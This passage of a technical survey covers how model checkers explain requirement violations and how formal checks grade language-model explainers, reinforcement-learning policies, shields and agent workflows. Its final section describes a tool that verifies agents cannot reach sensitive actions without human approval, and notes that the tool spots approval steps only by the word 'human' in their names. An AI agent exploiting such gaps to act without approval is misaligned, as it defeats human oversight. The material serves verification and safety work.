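Baier and colleagues combined grouping and refinement in a model of a laboratory with ten centrifuges that test samples for infection. An infected sample soaks 2 or 3 centimetres of a test strip per minute, and a clean one soaks 0 or 1. After three minutes, the centrifuge reports an infection if at least 4 centimetres are wet. The requirement was for the laboratory to eventually process every sample and report the right number of clean and infected ones. The model violated this requirement because the laboratory could report too many clean samples.

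The program has hundreds of lines, and grouping them by module and by shared action gave 53 groups, too many for the direct calculation. With refinement, the tool took less than 30 seconds and assigned half the responsibility each to Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler. The code for Centrifuge 5 used "≤" where it needed "=" when checking whether three minutes had passed, so it could stop early. After one minute, an infected sample has soaked at most 3 centimetres, and the centrifuge would report it as clean.

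The analysis reduced 53 candidates to two but did not identify which was faulty. The scheduler has a share of the responsibility because it could have avoided sending samples to Centrifuge 5, and an engineer had to read its code to see that the code was correct. This is also a single demonstration with one fault, so it is weak evidence about how well the method would work on a system with several faults.

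### Influence is not error or blame

A component can have a large share of the responsibility for a violation without being faulty. In the file-transfer protocol, one analysis traced the violation to the channel, which can lose messages. But the model includes an unreliable channel on purpose, and the protocol is supposed to handle lost messages.

A state with only one next step always has a share of 0, because freeing it changes nothing. A braking controller with a fixed rule therefore gets no share of the responsibility for any collision, however bad the rule is. Before the controller can get a share, the engineer has to let the rule vary, as with actual causes.

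Shares also depend on how the modeller encodes those choices. In one version of the philosophers model, choosing a fork and taking it are a single action, and the scheduler has all the responsibility. When Baier and colleagues split this action into two steps, the scheduler's share fell to 1/2 and the philosophers' modules received the rest.

Equal shares can also have opposite meanings. Two components get 1/2 each if either could have prevented the violation alone, but also if both had to act together. An engineer can repair whichever component is easier to repair in the first case, but must repair both in the second. A report of the shares should therefore include the smallest sets of components that could have prevented the violation.

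The game also assumes that the defender knows the exact state of the system. A real controller can't tell an empty road from one with an obstacle that the detector missed. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) addresses this with a stricter definition, under which a group is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have worked in every situation it could not distinguish from the real one.

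None of these measures is meant to assign moral blame, and Baier and colleagues say that theirs includes no moral considerations. In an example from the 2024 paper on actors, Rebeca fits ordinary glass instead of rock-proof glass, and Ada then breaks the window with a rock. Rebeca gets 2/3 of the responsibility because she could have prevented the damage on her own. Ada gets 1/6, and so does Julia, who threw nothing but might have thrown a rock if Ada hadn't.

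Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, find a similar pattern in a probabilistic model. Two vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. They collide unless at least one stops. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Both made the same decision, but the first vehicle's share of the responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that they would have collided even if both had braked, so neither vehicle's share includes it.

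## Putting the explanation into words and testing it against the model

A causal analysis may produce a set of readings, a formula such as M₁ ∧ M₃ or a list of responsibility shares. Many people who must act on the result, such as detector developers and safety managers, need it in plainer terms. Putting it into words can introduce new errors, because a clear sentence can still be wrong about the run.

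### From an analysed run to a readable account

Take the collision with the readings missed, seen, missed, seen. The earlier analyses found that both misses and the controller's decision to speed up at step 3 caused it. An engineer could turn this result into a readable account as follows:

1. Drop the values that the reader doesn't need. In the braking example, the column for "d > 0" only repeats what d already shows.
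2. Replace the model's names with the engineer's terms, so that "v = 2" becomes "a speed of 2".
3. State what the requirement demands and what happened instead.
4. Give each claim a step number, so that a reader can check it against the trace.

A poor explanation of this run might read:

> G (d > 0) failed in state (0, 1) because v was too high. The detector is unreliable and the vehicle did not brake.

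The speed in that state was 1, which is lower than at the start. The vehicle did brake, at steps 2 and 4, and a single run can't show how reliable a detector is. A better explanation would be:

> The vehicle must never reach the obstacle, but it did so in step 4, at speed 1. In step 1, the detector missed the obstacle, so the controller kept the maximum speed of 2 and the distance fell from 6 to 4. In step 2, the detector detected the obstacle, the controller slowed to 1, and the distance fell to 3. In step 3, the detector missed the obstacle again, the controller sped up to 2, and the distance fell to 1, which was too short to stop in. In step 4, the detector detected the obstacle and the controller slowed to 1, but the vehicle covered the remaining distance. Detecting the obstacle in step 1 or step 3 would have prevented the collision, if the other readings had stayed the same and the detector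 had worked from step 5 onwards. A controller that kept its speed after a miss would also have prevented it.

A reader can check most of this against the trace, but they need the model to check the last paragraph and the claim that the vehicle could no longer stop, because those concern runs that didn't happen.

### Templates and structured English

*A Language for Explaining Counterexamples* (Moreira and Campos, 2024) describes a tool that generates explanations from two files that an engineer writes in advance. One contains sentence templates, each for a particular pattern of formula. The other is a dictionary that translates expressions from the model into ordinary phrases. The tool finds the first template that fits the failed formula and fills its gaps with values from the counterexample.

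The example is a washing machine whose error code must always be 0 unless the machine is in its error state. The counterexample has three states with ten variables each. In the second state, the machine is overloaded, so it enters the error state and sets the code to 4. In the third, someone has removed enough laundry and the machine has moved on to checking the door, but the code is still 4. The tool's explanation gives the requirement in words, identifies the third state as the one that violates it, and reports the error code and the machine's state at that point.

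This is much easier to read than the trace, but it doesn't mention that the machine left the error state without resetting the code, which an engineer would need to know to repair it. The language can refer to earlier states, so someone could write a template that includes this, but only if they anticipated that kind of failure.

Templates copy their values from the trace, so the explanation can't contain made-up values, but a mistake in a template or the dictionary will recur in every explanation that uses it. If no pattern fits the formula, the user gets only a message saying so. Moreira and Campos describe several other tools that produce explanations in restricted English, including one for railways and one that retraces a robot's route step by step to explain why its mission plan failed.

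### Highlighted block diagrams

Control engineers often design systems as block diagrams, where blocks such as AND, OR and "delay" pass signals along wires. *Oeritte* (Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that explains a counterexample on the diagram itself. The tool first marks the values that made the formula false, much as the red dots described earlier do. When the user clicks one of these values, the tool works backwards through the blocks to find what produced it. If an AND block outputs "false" because one of its two inputs is false, the tool follows only that input. At a delay block, it goes back one step in time. It then colours the wires it followed and lists the relevant steps and values.

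Ovsiannikova and colleagues tried Oeritte on a fictitious implementation of the protection system for the US EPR, a nuclear reactor design. One requirement was that the system must cancel the command to lower the control rods if the operator issues a manual reset while a safety criterion is satisfied. The counterexample had only three steps but contained values for 375 variables.

The marks on the formula showed that the command was still active at step 2, although the operator had just issued a reset. When the researchers clicked on the command, the diagram showed that its value at step 2 came from a memory block and did not depend on that reset. The block kept the command active if either the reset had been active or the criterion had been satisfied one step earlier. The reset was active at step 0 and the criterion was satisfied from step 1 onwards, so the command stayed active. The researchers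 could not have learned this from the formula alone, because it doesn't mention the memory block.

Oeritte shows everything that determined a value, which can be more than an engineer wants. In the braking example, the final distance depends on the speed at every step, and each speed depends on a reading. Tracing back from the collision would therefore highlight all four readings, including the two sightings that slowed the vehicle. An engineer would still need a counterfactual test to find which readings to change. The tool also requires fixed rules inside the model, so any open choice, such as "seen" or "missed", has to be an input.

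### Displays for branching behaviour

When a requirement is about what remains possible, highlighting one run is not enough to explain why it fails. Suppose the vehicle must always be able to stop short of the obstacle. In the branching-time logic CTL, this is AG EF (v = 0 ∧ d > 0), where AG means "in every reachable state" and EF means "some run from here eventually reaches". The requirement fails at (1, 2). To see why, a reader needs a route to (1, 2), both steps out of it, and the fact that the vehicle stays put after either collision.

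*Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) displays this kind of evidence as a fragment of the state graph. The fragment can contain loops, so it is often more compact than a tree of runs. Some of its states are "closed", meaning that the fragment includes every step that leaves them. Here, (1, 2) and the two collision states would be closed, because the argument depends on there being no other way out. The states on the way to (1, 2) can stay open, since one route is enough. Inside each state, the tool draws the formula as a small tree and colours each part green if it is true there and red if false.

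Rensink found that the smallest evidence is not always the clearest. To show that "p until q" holds, it is enough to display a run where p is true until a final state where q is true. But q may also have been true earlier in the run, and then a shorter run would have been a more natural explanation. Rensink therefore also displays whether p and q are true in the intermediate states. The method is for small models, because people can't take in a picture of a large one. Rensink reports no test with users.

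ModelWisdom, which Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) present in *Model Visualization, Digest and Repair*, works with models written in the specification language TLA+. It lets users fold away parts of larger graphs to keep them manageable, colours the states that violate a property, and links each step to the line of code behind it. A language model then describes the TLA+ model's actions in words and suggests repairs.

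Chen and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a standard example about a can of black and white beans. They changed one number so that taking out two white beans reduced the count by only one. The tool highlighted the violations, and the language model restored the correct number. Chen and colleagues report no measurements beyond this example, and undoing a single change to a published model is an easy test. The repair process can also continue automatically until the model checker finds no errors, but this doesn't guarantee a sensible repair. For example, a vehicle that never moves satisfies G (d > 0).

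### Language models as explainers

A language model doesn't need a template for each kind of formula, and it can describe both where and how a failure happened. In later experiments, Moreira and Campos gave GPT-4o and LLaVa 1.5 a formula and its counterexample, or asked them to improve an explanation produced from the templates. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reports that the explanations were inconsistent and many were wrong. Running a capable enough model locally also cost too much.

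Both of those models are now old. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* tests a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight counterexamples from four hardware designs. The researchers wrote down the correct failing cycle, signals and mechanism for each case before running the model. An explanation counted as faithful only if it got all three right and made no unsupported claims about signals.

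| Criterion | Basic prompt | Improved prompt | Improved prompt, with hints for the two hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cycle | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct signal | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct mechanism | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Faithful overall | 3 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

With the basic prompt, the model sometimes reported the cycle where the signals began to diverge instead of the one where the requirement failed. The improved prompt included the failing step, so the perfect scores for the cycle show only that the model could repeat it. The improvement in identifying the mechanism is more meaningful, although clearer descriptions of the failure types in the prompt may explain part of it. Eight cases are also too few to give a reliable error rate.

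UPPAAi, by Dolog and colleagues, uses a language model to propose explanations and leaves the verdicts to the model checker UPPAAL. In one case, a user asked Claude to check a model of a conveyor belt that sorts boxes. When a sensor detects a black box, the controller starts a timer, and a pusher knocks the box off the belt 75 time units later. Red boxes should travel to the end of the belt, but UPPAAL found that a black box could reach it too.

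Claude suspected the timer. The controller had only one, and black boxes could follow each other at intervals of 10, so a second box would reset the timer before the pusher had dealt with the first. Claude tested this diagnosis with two queries:

- Can the first black box reach the end while the second is still at the start? UPPAAL's answer was no.
- Can the first black box reach the end in a run where the pusher removes the second? The answer was yes.

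These answers fit the diagnosis and count against some alternatives, such as a pusher that misses boxes at random, but they don't show that the timer caused the failure. Changing the model gave better evidence. With a separate timer for each black box, every box ended up in the right place. When Claude went back to a single timer, the sorting failed again.

In the versions with too few timers, a red box could also be removed from the belt, and nobody explained why. Claude argued that eight timers would always be enough but did not prove it. According to the paper's discussion, Claude explained the fault from the trace, but the session record shows that Claude never requested one.

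UPPAAL also refuted some of Claude's predictions. In a protocol that keeps two processes from using a resource at once, Claude expected that removing a time limit would break this protection. The protection held, but the change violated two other requirements. In a network model, Claude predicted that 1 in 64 runs would miss a deadline. The true figure was 2 in 64, and Claude had overlooked a second way to fail. Without the model checker, nothing would have warned the user about either mistake. Dolog and colleagues ran one session per case and describe their conclusions as judgements, not measurements.

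An engineer could test explanations of the braking example in the same way. Given the run with three misses, a language model might produce the explanation that the vehicle crashes only after two misses in a row. The engineer could then query for a collision without consecutive misses. The query would return a run such as the alternating one, which refutes the explanation.

### Rebuilding the run from the explanation

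Writing queries by hand is slow if there are hundreds of explanations to check. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, automate a different test. One neural network turns a formal result into text, a second network tries to rebuild the result from the text alone, and an ordinary program compares the rebuilt version with the original. If F(C) is the set of facts in the original and F(C′) is the set in the rebuilt version, the two scores are:

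soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

For example, suppose the facts are the four readings missed, seen, missed, seen, and the explanation is "The detector missed the obstacle at steps 1 and 2 and saw it at step 4." The rebuilt version has three facts, two of them correct, so soundness is 2/3 and completeness is 2/4. Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if the rebuilt version contains no wrong facts.

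They tested the method on 420 results from financial compliance workflows, including counterexamples and proofs. They compared all 16 pairings of four language models. In each pairing, one model wrote the explanation and another, or a separate copy of the same one, rebuilt the result. The best pairing used Claude Opus 4.5 for both tasks.

| System | Sound explanations |
|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single setting | 61.7% |
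| Trained networks, best setting for each type of result | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
| Best pair of language models, one attempt | 76.1% |

The trained networks had two advantages over the language models. The first network copies the names of states directly from the original, whereas the language models sometimes misspelled them or left some out. For the types of result that needed more original wording, the system also wrote an explanation with each of the 37 settings and kept the one whose rebuilt version covered the most of the original. The same comparison produced its score. The language models could have done this too, but Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that 37 attempts would take about 370 seconds per result, compared with 0.185 seconds for their networks. The 90.0% therefore measures the whole selection process and doesn't show that the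 trained networks write better explanations on a single attempt.

Of the 42 unsound explanations, 20 gave a correct state the wrong role, such as placing it in the wrong part of a proof. Another 14 omitted states, and the other eight described the structure wrongly, for example by presenting the repeating part of a lasso as its initial part. That last mistake would matter a great deal to an engineer, because it implies that behavior which repeats forever happens only once.

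The second network can also make mistakes. It soundly rebuilt 96.4% of the reference explanations known to be correct, so the test would reject a few good explanations. A more serious risk is that training two networks together could produce wording that only they interpret correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found no sign of this but could not rule it out.

A bigger limitation is that a text could get full marks by listing the four readings and the states they produced, without explaining anything. The better explanation of the braking run would also pass, but the test wouldn't check its claims about what would have prevented the collision, because those facts aren't in the run. An explanation that left out hundreds of irrelevant variables would score badly on completeness, even though leaving them out is part of explaining the run. Rodriguez and colleagues accept this and treat completeness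 as an editorial choice.

### Using a model checker to grade the explainer

A model checker can test the claims that reconstruction misses, because it has access to the whole model. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) use a model checker to grade language models that explain the decisions of a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state. They break explanations into simple claims, such as "this action is the best one" or "the goal is out of reach from here", and ask the language model about each kind of claim separately.

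The test works as follows:

1. The model checker Storm computes the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state, and the same probability after each possible action. For questions about danger, it also computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state.
2. A program selects up to 20 test cases for each of ten kinds of question. It favours difficult ones, such as two states that are almost equally safe or a state where only one action is best.
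3. The language model receives a description of the environment and the question, and answers in a fixed format.
4. The program compares the answer with Storm's result.

Gross and Spieker used seven small environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a scheduling task. The average scores were 0.85 for Qwen3.5, 0.70 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.43 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, while random answers scored 0.51. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.55 on randomly selected cases, about the same as guessing, so a random sample would not have revealed its weakness on harder cases. Across all the comparisons, however, choosing difficult cases had a modest effect, lowering the score in 75 of 220 and raising it in 61.

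The averages also hide large differences between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle but only 0.59 on the scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53, so its explanations of scheduling decisions would deserve much less trust. Gross and Spieker suggest that scores from small formal models can indicate how far to trust the same explainer where no such model exists, but the large gap between these two environments makes that inference risky. They also note that rewording an environment's description could change the scores.

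Gross and Spieker describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The test grades short answers, so a language model could answer every question correctly and then combine the facts wrongly in a paragraph. Most questions also concern the best possible behaviour, not what a particular policy does. An explainer might correctly state that braking is the safest action in some state but wrongly give this as the reason the policy braked, when the policy would have braked there regardless of the danger.

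## Explaining violations by reinforcement-learning policies

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding or penalizing its actions and adjusting it to collect more reward. The policy is usually a neural network, so an engineer can't read its rules as they could the braking controller's. Rewards may also fail to express a requirement fully. For example, a vehicle rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions may learn a policy that sometimes crashes but has a high average score. Testing single decisions won't reliably find such faults. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate a safety requirement because errors build up over a long run. Engineers therefore check the policy together with its environment.

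### Checking the policy's own choices

The engineer describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, each state offers one or more actions, and each action leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, describes how the tool of that name combines the MDP with a trained policy:

1. Ask the policy which action it chooses in the start state.
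2. Keep that action's next states and their probabilities, and discard the other actions.
3. Do the same in each new state until there are no new states.
4. Give the result to the model checker Storm, which calculates how likely a violation is.

The first three steps produce a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no remaining choice of actions. It is often much smaller than the MDP because it omits every state that the policy never reaches. If the policy chooses its actions at random, each action in the chain must be weighted by its probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extended the method to these policies, provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

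Suppose a trained policy replaces the braking controller, and the detector misses the obstacle with probability 0.1 at each step. The probability of a collision within four steps must be at most 0.01, which is written P≤0.01 (F≤4 (d = 0)) in PCTL, a logic that adds probabilities to CTL. If the policy speeds up after a miss, as the original controller did, the collision probability is 0.028 and the check fails, but if it keeps its speed, the probability is 0.0019 and the check passes.

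The method queries the actual network, so it doesn't simplify the policy. Everything else comes from the MDP, and the result holds only if the MDP is accurate. The figure of 0.0019, for example, assumes that misses are independent. If the policy works from camera images, the MDP also needs a model of perception like those described earlier. The chain includes only states that the policy reaches in the model, so the check doesn't cover what the policy does if a real vehicle skids into any other state.

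### Why a counterexample needs several runs

A single collision refutes "the vehicle never hits the obstacle" but not "the probability of a collision is at most 0.01". *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) therefore defines a counterexample to such a bound as a set of finite runs that end in a violation and whose total probability exceeds the bound. Each run stops at its first violation, so no run is a prefix of another and their probabilities can be added.

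For example, suppose the bound is 0.01 and the violating runs have probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.002. The first two add up to 0.009, which the requirement allows. All three, which total 0.011, are needed to show that the requirement is violated.

The policy that speeds up after a miss has seven violating runs of up to four steps:

| Readings | Probability |
|---|---|
| missed, seen, missed, seen | 0.0081 |
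| seen, missed, missed, seen | 0.0081 |
| seen, missed, seen, missed | 0.0081 |
| missed, missed, missed | 0.0010 |
| three misses and one sighting (three runs) | 0.0009 each |

Any two of the first three runs have a total probability of 0.0162, so the smallest counterexample contains two runs. The run with three misses is the shortest violation but only an eighth as likely as the most probable ones. An engineer who wants to reduce the risk should start with the three runs that have two misses. Keeping the same speed after a miss removes them all.

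To find the most probable runs, Han and colleagues give each step a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Multiplying probabilities along a run then corresponds to adding lengths, so the most probable run is the shortest path. Their program lists paths in order of increasing length until their total probability exceeds the bound.

The resulting sets can be far too large to read. In one very small chain, the smallest counterexample has 689 runs, which differ only in how often they repeat a loop. In a protocol for electing a leader among computers, the number of runs reached millions. Han and colleagues therefore also describe sets of runs with regular expressions, where a single star can stand for any number of repetitions.

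*Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) surveys two other ways to shorten a counterexample. A critical subsystem is a part of the chain in which the probability of a violation is still above the bound. A critical command set is a part of the written model that is enough to produce such a subsystem. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes how Storm generates critical command sets. These help less if the fault is in a trained policy, because the written model describes the environment and not the network. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) uses minimal submodels to guide the policy's training.

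### Ordering platelets

Gross used COOL-MC to check a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets last only about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. The state includes the day of the week, the pending order and the amount of stock of each age. The policy can order between 0 and 30 units on weekdays and nothing at weekends. Its training penalized a missing unit five times as heavily as an expired one.

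The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for the policy has only 5,209. Storm calculated these probabilities for 200 steps, which represent 100 days because each day takes two steps:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The stock runs out | 2.9% |
| The stock reaches its maximum of 30 units | 1.05% |
| The stock runs out without having been below 5 units before | 1.5% |

The policy would pass a requirement that the stock run out with a probability of at most 5%, but passing doesn't guarantee that it meets demand, because the stock counts as empty in the model only if nothing is left after the morning delivery. If demand exceeds the stock one day and a new order arrives the next morning, the property doesn't register a stockout, even though patients may have gone without platelets.

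Gross may be too optimistic in concluding from the last row that about half of the stockouts follow a gradual decline that would give staff time to act. The query counts any earlier dip below 5 units as a warning, even if the stock recovered and then ran out suddenly weeks later.

The study used four methods to explain the policy:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature pruning | Disconnects one input from the network and repeats the check | Without the amount of the freshest stock, the probability of running out rose by 1,048%, to about a third |
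| Permutation importance | Shuffles one input's values between states and records whether the action changes | The amounts of stock of each age had the most influence |
| Action labelling | Labels each state with the chosen order, so that queries can refer to it | The policy never chose some order sizes |
| Action replacement | Replaces one order size with another everywhere and repeats the check | Ordering 6 units instead of 14 changed the probability of running out from 2.9% to 2.87% |

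These results have other possible interpretations. Pruning sets an input to zero, and the network may respond as if there were no fresh stock, so the first result may not measure only the loss of information. Gross takes the last result to mean that the policy orders 14 units when stock is plentiful. The policy chose that order in 11.8% of the reachable states, but this figure doesn't show how often it visits them. If it rarely does, changing the order would also have little effect.

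The study gives probabilities and rankings but no violating runs. A manager could learn from it which inputs matter overall, but not which sequence of orders and demand typically empties the shelves. Applying Han and colleagues' method to the same chain could supply such sequences.

The model was small enough for Storm to also calculate the best possible policy, which ran out of stock with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained policy was far from optimal by this measure. The best policy's tiny probability depends heavily on the model, which limits demand to 20 units a day and uses data from a single Dutch region. Gross warns that the results may not transfer to other hospitals.

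Explanations can also expose a weakness in a policy that performs well. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a policy achieved the highest possible probability of survival in a model based on about 17,000 patient records. However, it relied mainly on the doses patients had already received rather than on their changing condition, so it might fail on patients unlike those in the data.

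### Asking a language model for a safer action

In an earlier study, *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) tried to repair policies as well as explain them. They trained a policy for a cleaning robot and used model checking to find the states where its chosen action could lead directly to a violation. For each state, they asked GPT-4 Turbo what had gone wrong and which action would have been better. They then replaced the policy's action with the suggested one and repeated the check.

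The table gives the probability of each violation. The baseline always switched to the policy's second choice.

| Violation | Original policy | Language model, given a description in English | Language model, given the model's code | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| charging at the wrong time | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| changing rooms at the wrong time | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
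| idling at the wrong time | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

With the English description, the language model did better than the baseline only on energy, and the robot still ran out in 40% of runs. A more specific description reduced this to 26.5%, so the result depended strongly on the prompt. Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of 44 explanations to be correct, but they admit this judgement may be subjective. In a later test, they instead compare answers with a model checker's results.

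The method can repair only mistakes that are still avoidable one step before the violation. In the braking example, it would miss the decision to speed up at (3, 1), which comes two steps before the collision.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) presents an approach in which a language model edits the weights of a policy network and Storm checks the result. In one experiment, the check showed that repairing a policy with a data set had broken a requirement the policy previously met. As future work, the paper proposes using the approach to repair policies trained by reinforcement learning.

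### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks actions too likely to violate a requirement. It can work during or after training, and the policy can choose any action the shield doesn't block. Shields are often large tables of states and permitted actions, which are almost as hard to understand as a neural network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain shields.

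Their method first calculates the risk of taking action a in state s over the next h steps:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′. The last term is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′ in the remaining steps. An action's risk is therefore the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and the safest actions afterward. The user sets a threshold, and the method sorts states into four categories.

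The last column below applies the categories to a version of the braking example in which a policy receives the exact distance and chooses whether to brake or speed up. The threshold is 0.

| Category | Definition | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | every action's risk is within the threshold | 8 states, such as (6, 2) |
| Critical | some actions are within the threshold and others are not | 6 states, such as (3, 1), where only braking is allowed |
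| Dangerous | no violation yet, but every action exceeds the threshold | (1, 2) |
| Unsafe | the requirement has been violated | (0, 1) and (0, 2) |

In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the action with the lowest risk. The explanation then has three levels:

1. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, shows which category the state belongs to and why. In the braking example, one question could be whether the distance is at least 4, since all of those states are safe.
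2. A second decision tree shows which actions the shield allows in a critical state, or which action is safest in a dangerous one.
3. An execution tree shows how a blocked action could lead to a violation even if the system took the safest actions afterwards.

The execution tree for speeding up at (3, 1) is a single run, in which the vehicle reaches (1, 2), brakes and still hits the obstacle at (0, 1). If outcomes depend on chance, the tree has branches. In one experiment, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips in the wrong direction with probability 0.05. The risk threshold is 0.075, and the shield forbids a move north from one position. The execution tree for that move contains runs into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, so it is a probabilistic counterexample to the claim that the move is safe enough. The method finds these runs in order of probability, as Han and colleagues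 do. Because the search stops once the total passes the threshold, the true risk may be higher than 0.08.

Rieder and colleagues also tested the method on simulated highways and on an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. The table compares the size of the shield's lookup table with the number of nodes in each tree, with averages in the last column.

| Environment | Lookup table | One tree for the whole shield | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree |
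|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

All the trees are much smaller than the lookup tables. Splitting the explanation into levels helps most when the speed can vary. In three of the six environments, a Level 1 tree and an average Level 2 tree together have more nodes than the single tree. Individual Level 2 trees can also be much larger than average. With two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes. For three lanes and variable speed, the paper's appendix gives different sizes, just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and 36 for Level 2. The paper gives no sizes for the execution trees.

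Keeping the trees small also depends on having good questions. Engineers supplied some of these, such as how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues say the largest Level 1 tree would shrink considerably with another such question, but writing it would take more knowledge of the problem.

The explanations were not tested on people. Tree size was used as the measure of explainability, and a user study was left to future work. The trees also explain only why the shield blocks an action, not why the policy would have chosen it.

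A shield can allow unsafe actions if its model is inaccurate. With three lanes and variable speed, a few crashes occurred during training despite the shield because the model didn't match the simulator exactly. The explanations come from the same model, so they would have classified the actions that led to those crashes as safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically, so users don't have to write or inspect it. However, users who never look at the model are less likely to notice such a mismatch. A shield also needs accurate information about the current state. If the braking vehicle's shield and policy got the distance from the same detector, and the detector missed the obstacle, the shield could allow the vehicle to speed up.

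## Checking and repairing the workflows of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as searching a database, sending an email or handing work to another agent. Engineers can't check such an agent by querying it in every state, as they can with a small trained policy. Its state includes all the text it has read, so there are far too many states to query, and the same text can lead to different actions. Engineers therefore model the system around the language model and allow for any decision it could make.

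### What the model includes

Many agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) represent work as a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a call to a tool or a person's approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. If several agents work at once, the model being checked must also include the messages between them and the locks that stop two agents from using the same file or machine at the same time.

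If the language model can approve a draft or return it for changes, the graph has an edge for each option, and the check must cover both. As with the detector in the braking example, if the check passes, the requirement holds whichever option the model selects, but a counterexample may be spurious.

The check does not determine whether the text is correct. It can establish that a person approves every email before it goes out, but not that the email is accurate or that the person read it carefully.

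A language model can write such a model. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans from English into transition systems and LTL formulas, which a model checker then tested. This method gave no usable result for 6.9% of plans and correctly classified 95.9% of the rest as valid or invalid. GPT-5 did better, at 99.6%, when it judged the plans directly. Some of the transition systems also passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

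### Extracting the graph from code

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this translation by extracting the graph from the developer's code. It converts workflows from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) to a common format.

The tool first checks for structural faults, such as a loop with no way out. In one example, an agent sorts emails into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step. The tool reports a witness path, a route through the graph that shows the fault: start, classify, router, normal handler, draft response. This counterexample needs little explanation, because the fault is at its last step. A test would find the fault only if it included a normal email.

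The tool can also check policies about the order of steps. It translates each policy into a small automaton, combines it with the workflow graph as in LTL model checking, and searches for a path that violates the policy. In one workflow, the search found a path where nobody reviewed a drafted email, a violation that ten random runs had missed.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural faults, and ten had no step for human approval. These figures don't show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included known faults to see whether the tool would detect them. Some of the ten workflows without an approval step performed low-risk tasks that may not need one. The tool treats every branch as possible, so it can raise false alarms, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often it does.

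The policies can also mean something different from what their writers intended. As the paper defines "draft → F review", an agent violates it only by drafting again before a review. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it unreviewed and stops would pass, even though the policy appears to require a review of every draft. Another sample policy, "deploy → F approve", is meant to ensure that someone approves a software release, but it requires the approval after the release. The policy language can't directly express "no release until approval", because it doesn't allow "not" in front of the first part of an "until" formula.

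A separate check tests whether a workflow can reach a sensitive action without a person's approval. The tool deletes every human step from the graph and reports a violation if a path to a sensitive action remains. However, in LangGraph workflows it recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would overlook one called "manager sign-off".

### Repairing a protocol from counterexamples

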